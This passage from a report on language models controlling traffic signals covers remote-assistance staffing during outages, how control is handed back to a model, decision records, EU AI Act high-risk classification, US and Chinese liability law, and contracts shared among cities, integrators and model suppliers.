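Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two per vehicle. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and by other drivers, so it doesn't show how many requests went unanswered. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's own staff or tow trucks. First responders moved two more cars.

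City officials described a worse day than Waymo's figures suggest. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, at a hearing in March 2026, the head of the emergency department said problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's figures come from its own records, and the company has an interest in how they look. The two accounts may also cover different hours, since she was describing the time when "the city went dark". Waymo apologised for the failures in communication.

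According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo blamed a surge in requests for delays in remote assistance and on the emergency line. A traffic management centre should keep a separate line, with its own staff, for fire and ambulance crews, so that the most urgent calls don't wait behind hundreds of routine requests.

The cars lacked a free remote worker to answer them, and distance was probably not the main cause of the stops. Some of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, which angered one city supervisor. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way network delay of 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. That difference of a tenth of a second is trivial compared with a two-minute stop.

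Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. This means fewer human checks during an emergency, which is reasonable only if the cars handle dark signals well without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo does not report how many of them needed a remote worker.

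Waymo's cars are an imperfect comparison for traffic signals, because Waymo's remote workers give advice that the car may reject, whereas a signal operator takes control. A waiting car also blocks the road, but a signal can keep running a conventional plan while it waits for an operator, which is a strong reason to let the fallback controller act first and the operator second.

### How many operators a city needs

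The basic calculation is

operators kept busy = requests per hour × hours needed for each request

Handling time has to include the time an operator needs to understand the situation. Suppose 12 requests arrive per hour on an ordinary day, and each takes five minutes to handle, including two to understand the situation. The requests would then take up all of one operator's time (12 × 5 = 60 minutes per hour). One operator would not be enough, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and the queue would keep growing. The table uses a standard queueing formula for random arrivals and varying handling times.

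| Operators | Chance that a request has to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost certain | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 33% | 100 s |
| 3 | 9% | 14 s |

Now suppose a storm raises the rate to 120 requests an hour. The city would need more than ten operators to keep up. Three can handle 36 an hour, so after an hour 84 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait over two hours. If the rate then falls back to 12 an hour, the operators need another three and a half hours to clear the backlog.

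Real figures for these inputs are scarce. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven self-driving companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff intervene. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough staff depends on the request rate. A city testing a language model should record from the first day the number of requests and the time each one takes.

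Hiring enough operators for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, so a city should also reduce their workload, which it can do by grouping requests by road. If the 120 requests come from ten roads with 12 intersections each, and an operator can deal with a whole road in 15 minutes, the load falls from ten operators to two and a half, so three could just keep up.

Grouping also helps when a jam has to clear in a particular order. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. Similarly, an operator controlling traffic signals has to clear the junction at the front of a jam before giving more green time to the traffic behind it.

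The remaining requests should be handled in order of urgency rather than arrival. A blocked hospital entrance should come before a long queue on a side street, and the software should withdraw any request whose cause has disappeared. Busy operators will still miss things. In a study of air traffic controllers' errors, workload was higher when the error occurred than at another point in the same session, and busy controllers seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft so they could follow more important ones.

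### Giving control back

An operator should return control only when the reason for the takeover no longer applies. In the crash example, this means the lane is open, the detectors work, no preemption is active and the queue is short enough for normal timings. The operator also has to close the incident report, because otherwise the model may set the lane's weight back to zero as soon as it regains control.

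Before the model regains control, it can go through a trial in which its proposals have no effect. Software checks each proposal against the timing rules, and the operator compares a few with the traffic on camera. At one proposal every 30 seconds, a ten-minute trial produces 20. A model that gets 10% of its decisions wrong would still have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of making no mistakes in that time. Over 30 minutes and 60 proposals, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A short trial can therefore catch a badly broken model, but not one that is slightly worse than usual.

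During the trial, traffic also responds to the operator's decisions, not the model's, so the trial may not reveal that a proposal that looks sensible for the next 30 seconds would lead to a jam ten minutes later. Control should therefore return gradually, with the model working first in feedback mode and then in autonomous mode. Bilal and colleagues describe a similar practice in computer networks, where engineers try a change on a small part of the system and set conditions that reverse it automatically. A city that has taken over a whole road could return one intersection to the model first and take it back if the queue passes a set length.

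Returning control to the model needs the same clear acceptance as the takeover. The operator offers control, the system confirms that the model is ready, and the controller starts a new numbered period. Because an operator may forget to return control, the system should prompt them after a set time without action to confirm whether the takeover is still needed. If nobody answers, the conventional controller should take over rather than the model, because nobody has confirmed that the model's problem is solved.

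The intersection then has to resynchronise its signals with those at neighbouring intersections. According to the National Academies, this takes one to five cycles after a preemption, or two to ten minutes with a 120-second cycle. A long manual takeover can disturb the timing just as much.

Suppose the green now starts 30 seconds late and the controller may change each cycle by up to 20%, or 24 seconds. It can shorten two cycles by 15 seconds each, or lengthen four cycles by a total of 90 seconds so that the green matches the next one in the series. Shortening is faster here, but when pedestrians use both crossings at the example intersection, the cycle cannot be shorter than 110 seconds, so the correction takes three cycles.

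*Minimizing Signal Transition Impact at Intersections* compared two such methods for an intersection in Reno, Nevada, using a simulator connected to real control equipment. The method that shortens cycles finished the transition sooner, and the order of the phases also mattered. These results may not hold on a busier road, where short greens could let queues grow again.

Some controllers keep track of the coordinated plan in the background, so they can rejoin it immediately without a transition. This is useful after a brief takeover. After a long one, the ordinary plan may not provide enough green time for the queues that built up. The National Academies list a temporary plan with different timings as another option. The operator could run that plan until the queues clear, then return control to the model.

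## Records, law and responsibility for signal decisions

When a signal decision causes harm, the city has to establish who made it and whether that person could have done better. This is usually clear when a police officer runs the signals by hand from the signal cabinet, but less clear when a language model runs them, because several organisations shape each decision and the operator may only have clicked "approve".

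### A ten-second approval

Suppose a crash blocks the eastbound lane at the example intersection, where a model works in feedback mode. The incident report wrongly puts the crash in the westbound lane, so the model's input shows a long queue in an eastbound lane that appears open. The model proposes moving five seconds of green from north–south to east–west through traffic. The operator approves the change ten seconds later. The new greens of 30 and 40 seconds break no rule, and the safety filter passes them.

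The queue on the north approach starts at 20 vehicles in a lane that holds 57. Under the old plan it would have grown by five vehicles per 120-second cycle and blocked the junction behind it after about 15 minutes. With five seconds less green, it grows by about 7.5 vehicles per cycle and blocks that junction after ten minutes. An ambulance reaches the junction 12 minutes after the approval. Preemption gives it a green light, but the cars in front of it can't move because the lane ahead is full.

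| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| City | The choice of system, the mode, the staffing and the number of proposals per operator | How often its reviewers miss wrong plans, if it had tested them |
| Operator | Whether to approve, edit or reject the plan | That the eastbound lane was blocked, if a working camera covered it and there was time to look |
| Integrator (the company that connected the model to the signals) | The prompt, the data feeds, the safety filter and the approval screen | That incident reports sometimes name the wrong lane |
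| Model supplier | The model, its updates and its documentation | How readily the model accepts a false report, but nothing about this junction |

The ten seconds prove little by themselves. An operator who receives 24 proposals an hour has two and a half minutes for each and could have opened the camera view. An operator who receives 360 an hour has only ten seconds for each, and the fault lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

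The integrator could probably have prevented the delay more easily than anyone else. It could have added a fixed rule that compared the incident report with the stop-line detector data and held the proposal until someone checked the camera.

How much the approval mattered also depends on when the ambulance arrived. If it had arrived after 16 minutes, the junction would have been blocked under either plan, so the same mistake by the operator would have caused much less of the delay.

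### What the record should contain

Nobody can settle these questions from the plan and the operator's name alone. A sufficient record would look something like this:

| Record | Contents | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Detector counts and the incident report, with arrival times | Whether the error was there before the model received the data |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Whether an update had changed the model's behaviour |
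| Prompt | The full instructions, traffic data and stored advice | What the model had to work with |
| Proposal | The five-second change and the stated reasons | What the operator read |
| Filter changes | Every trimmed or blocked request, here none | Whether the plan on the street was the model's own |
| Approval | The operator, the time taken, the camera views opened and the number of proposals waiting | Whether the operator had time to check, and did |
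| Mode | Every change between autonomous, feedback and manual control | Whether the plan needed approval at all |
| Lamp states | Each change of lights, as the cabinet recorded it | What drivers saw |

The lamp states in the record have to come from the cabinet, because the central software logs only what it requested. The clocks also have to agree. Suppose the control room's clock runs 20 seconds ahead of the cabinet's, and the operator approves a plan at 17:08:10 by the control room's clock. If the plan starts ten seconds later, the cabinet logs the start at 17:08:00. An investigator would conclude that the system had acted without approval.

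Some designs need a fuller record than a log of prompts and answers. In *TrafficClaw*, the agent's own code and stored lessons change as it works, so the city would also need copies of both as they stood at the time of the decision.

The model's written reasons belong in the record because they may have influenced the operator, but they don't prove what caused the proposal, since a model's explanation can differ from how it reached its output. Investigators could test the cause better by running the same model version 20 times on the logged prompt, which puts the crash in the wrong lane, and 20 times on a copy with the lane corrected. If the model proposes the change 19 times with the false report and twice with the corrected one, the false report very probably caused the proposal. This test only works if the supplier still has that version, and suppliers of online models regularly withdraw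 old ones.

Storage is a minor obstacle. A city of 1,200 intersections, making 48,000 cycle decisions an hour as estimated earlier, would produce about 2.1 terabytes of records in six months if each record takes ten kilobytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive. Camera footage takes far more space, so a city might keep only the footage from around incidents and disputed decisions.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

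Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the ambulance case, the integrator is probably the provider and the city is the deployer. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents under EU Law* that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model is regulated separately from that model. The model's supplier has duties for the model, and the agent's provider has duties for the whole system.

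*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act does not specify which data to record, so a provider could argue that a log without the prompt or the number of waiting proposals is enough. European standards should eventually narrow that choice, but Nannini and colleagues found that the main standard on logging and oversight was still a working draft in early 2026.

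The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. At an intersection, a stop button meets the last requirement only if a conventional controller takes over the lights.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the city's own duties as a deployer. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death caused indirectly by a malfunction, so it could cover the death of a patient because of the blocked junction. A deployer that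 is also an employer must tell its workers about the system before using it. This duty is relevant because logging which camera views an operator opens is also a way of monitoring the operator.

Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the logs are on the integrator's servers, the city may have none to keep. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, gives injured people three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A city that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence that would clear its operator.

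### Is a timing optimiser a safety component?

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, in SpringLex's copy, lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The dispute is over whether a program that shortens queues is a safety component.

The dispute was already under way while the Act was still a proposal. Members of the European Parliament were then working to separate management systems from safety components, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*. The traffic-management industry also contributed to the dispute through a position paper from TM2.0 (2023) on the listing of road traffic.

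The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since rewritten the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to a recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. A supplier could cite this recital and describe its product purely as a way to cut delay.

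But the recital's exclusion concerns the system's purpose, and a timing optimiser could still qualify because its failure is dangerous. However, if a safety filter and a conflict monitor prevent conflicting greens and short yellows, the supplier can argue that a model failure only causes delay. The best responses to this argument are the ambulance case and the elderly pedestrians in Virtual Traffic Police who ran out of time under a legal plan.

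The European Commission's examples favour treating a model that changes the lights as high-risk. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page includes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals. It lists gridlock and the obstruction of ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction in a similar system that gives some road users priority. By contrast, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude a traffic-flow analytics platform that does not directly trigger changes, as well as "optimisation-oriented" systems with no direct protective function. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the draft a narrow gateway to high-risk status.

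One of the draft's reasons in favour of the analytics platform, that traffic systems can function without it, is hard to reconcile with the Act. *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function. The Commission's page treats a system that detects overweight loads on bridges as high-risk and compares it to an emergency button, because the bridge can operate without it. Every city with a working fallback can run its signals without the language model, so that fact cannot show whether the model is a safety component.

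Feedback mode is the least certain case. A person must approve the model's plan before it takes effect, so a provider could argue that the model does not directly trigger any change. The Commission's electricity examples support both sides. It classes a tool that detects anomalies and supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution as high-risk, but not a tool that warns a grid control centre of possible outages, because the warning only adds to the operators' options.

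If human approval takes a system out of the high-risk category, Article 14 no longer requires that approval to be effective. A city could then avoid the oversight rules by having someone approve every recommendation in ten seconds. Article 14 gives some reason to reject that reading, because it specifically mentions automation bias in high-risk systems that only make recommendations.

The classification is not yet settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026, two months before the EU adopted the new definition. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Until then,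 a city whose model changes the lights without approval should assume that the system is high-risk.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those for road traffic. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. If the ambulance case happened in an EU city today, Articles 12, 14 and 26 would not yet apply.

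If a city starts using a system before December 2027, the high-risk rules do not initially apply to it unless someone significantly changes its design. But because the user is a public authority, the provider and the city must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

It is unclear whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Suppliers often release several a year, and each release could end the grace period early. An agent that keeps learning raises a harder problem. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. TrafficClaw's memory changes, so it would have this problem unless the city kept a history of that memory.

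### The United States and China

American law emphasises traffic engineering and the liability of public bodies. The federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices sets the national standard for what signals must show road users, whatever program chooses the timings. Its 2009 edition, since replaced, recommended that agencies record all timing changes and let only authorised people make them. That advice predates language models, and it leaves open whether a general authorisation is enough in autonomous mode, where a program makes thousands of changes a day.

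An injured person who sues a city usually has to overcome some form of government immunity, which differs from state to state. In the 1960 New York case *Weiss v. Fote*, the plaintiffs argued that Buffalo had made the clearance interval at a traffic signal too short. The state's highest court ruled for the city because officials had studied the intersection and had a reasonable basis for choosing four seconds. It held that juries should not second-guess such a plan unless officials adopted it without adequate study or a reasonable basis. The court added that a city must keep reviewing its plan in light of how it works in practice.

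A ten-second approval is hardly a study, so a city would have a better defence if it had tested the model before adopting it, recorded the results and set limits on its use. Adopting the system would then be the decision that deserves protection, but a court would still have to decide whether that protection extends to each plan the system produces. A section of California's Government Code similarly protects public bodies when an employee with discretionary authority approved a design in advance and a reasonable employee could have done so. That section covers the construction and improvement of public property, so a half-hour change to signal timings may fall outside it.

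In China, authority over the signals is more concentrated. The Road Traffic Safety Law makes police traffic departments responsible for road traffic safety in their areas. It also counts an officer's directions as a traffic signal and requires road users to follow them when an officer is directing traffic at the scene, which gives the officer's priority over the lights a clear legal basis. The same police force may also run the AI system, as in Shanghai, so there is less doubt about which public body is responsible for it.

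China's main rules on generative AI probably do not apply to a large language model that controls traffic signals. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. A signal controller in a police control room is not offered to the public, although it affects drivers. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the EU, but the logs do not have to include the reasons for a signal decision.

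China's State Compensation Law lets citizens claim compensation for some official wrongs. It does not list poor signal timing, but a general clause covers other unlawful acts that injure or kill. A claimant would have to show that the approval was unlawful, not just unwise. The requirements that ruled out full online control for Traffic-R1 may have come from local rules or the traffic authority's own policy rather than national law.

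### Blame without control

The argument against relying on a named overseer is that they can be blamed for failures they had no real power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the ambulance case, the city could point to the operator's click without having to explain why one person received so many proposals.

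A fatal crash in Arizona shows how this can happen. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Vasquez could have braked, so she had more control than an operator whose camera is broken. Even so, the criminal case dealt only with her part in a failure that investigators also traced to her employer.

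The argument for naming someone is that a system can easily go unsupervised when everybody is responsible for it. When the junction blocks, one person has to be able to reject the plan without first calling the supplier. Article 26 likewise requires overseers to have authority as well as training. The professional association IAPP adds in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording a named reviewer, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom they call next, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

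The two arguments are compatible if the person named as responsible has real power. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They also describe oversight in layers. For traffic signals, an operator would check individual plans, an engineer would look for patterns of error over weeks, and a compliance officer would enforce the legal and contractual rules. A named manager should also answer for the workload and have the authority to switch the model off across the city, since otherwise only the operator's name would appear in the log.

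A city can also judge an operator's mistake by giving other operators test plans with the same kind of error, on the same screen and under the same workload. If 90% of them catch the error, the operator who missed it probably bears some responsibility. In the Caskade experiment, participants followed 57% of the wrong advice. If operators approve the faulty test plans at that rate, missing the error is a normal result of the design, and disciplining one operator will not prevent the next case.

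### Sharing duties by contract

The 2026 Singapore Consensus applies similar ideas to AI agents in general. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. They find that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of these can make an agent reliable alone.

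That describes the ambulance case well, but it does not decide who pays or who should have acted. The consensus has no legal force and is not about traffic. It also describes some of the practices as much less mature than others, especially for systems with several agents, such as CoLLMLight. If the advice behind a bad green light came from a neighbouring intersection's data, the record would have to trace it from one intersection to the next.

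Contracts can turn shared responsibility into specific duties. The integrator can guarantee that the filter enforces the city's timing rules and that incident reports are checked against the detectors. The supplier can agree to announce new versions in advance and to keep old ones available for replay. The city should have the right to copy all logs as they are created, so that it has its own copies before any dispute begins. The city can in turn agree to limit the number of proposals per operator.

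The city also has to check whether its supplier allows this use. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's draft guidance applies the high-risk duties to suppliers of multi-purpose AI unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documents, marketing and contracts. Many suppliers will therefore have good reason to exclude these uses. An integrator that connects the model to traffic signals despite such an exclusion takes on the provider's duties, and the supplier will have promised it little help.

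EU law limits how vague suppliers can be about such matters. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Under the 2026 amendments, breaches of this requirement can lead to a fine.

A contract can also settle who reimburses whom, for example by making the integrator pay if the filter failed. It doesn't bind the patient in the ambulance, who never signed it and can still sue the city or the manufacturer where the law allows. If the contract caps the supplier's liability, someone else, most likely the city, has to cover the rest. Before signing, the city should compare the cap with the cost of a serious injury, because a cap based on the software's annual fee may cover only a small part of it.
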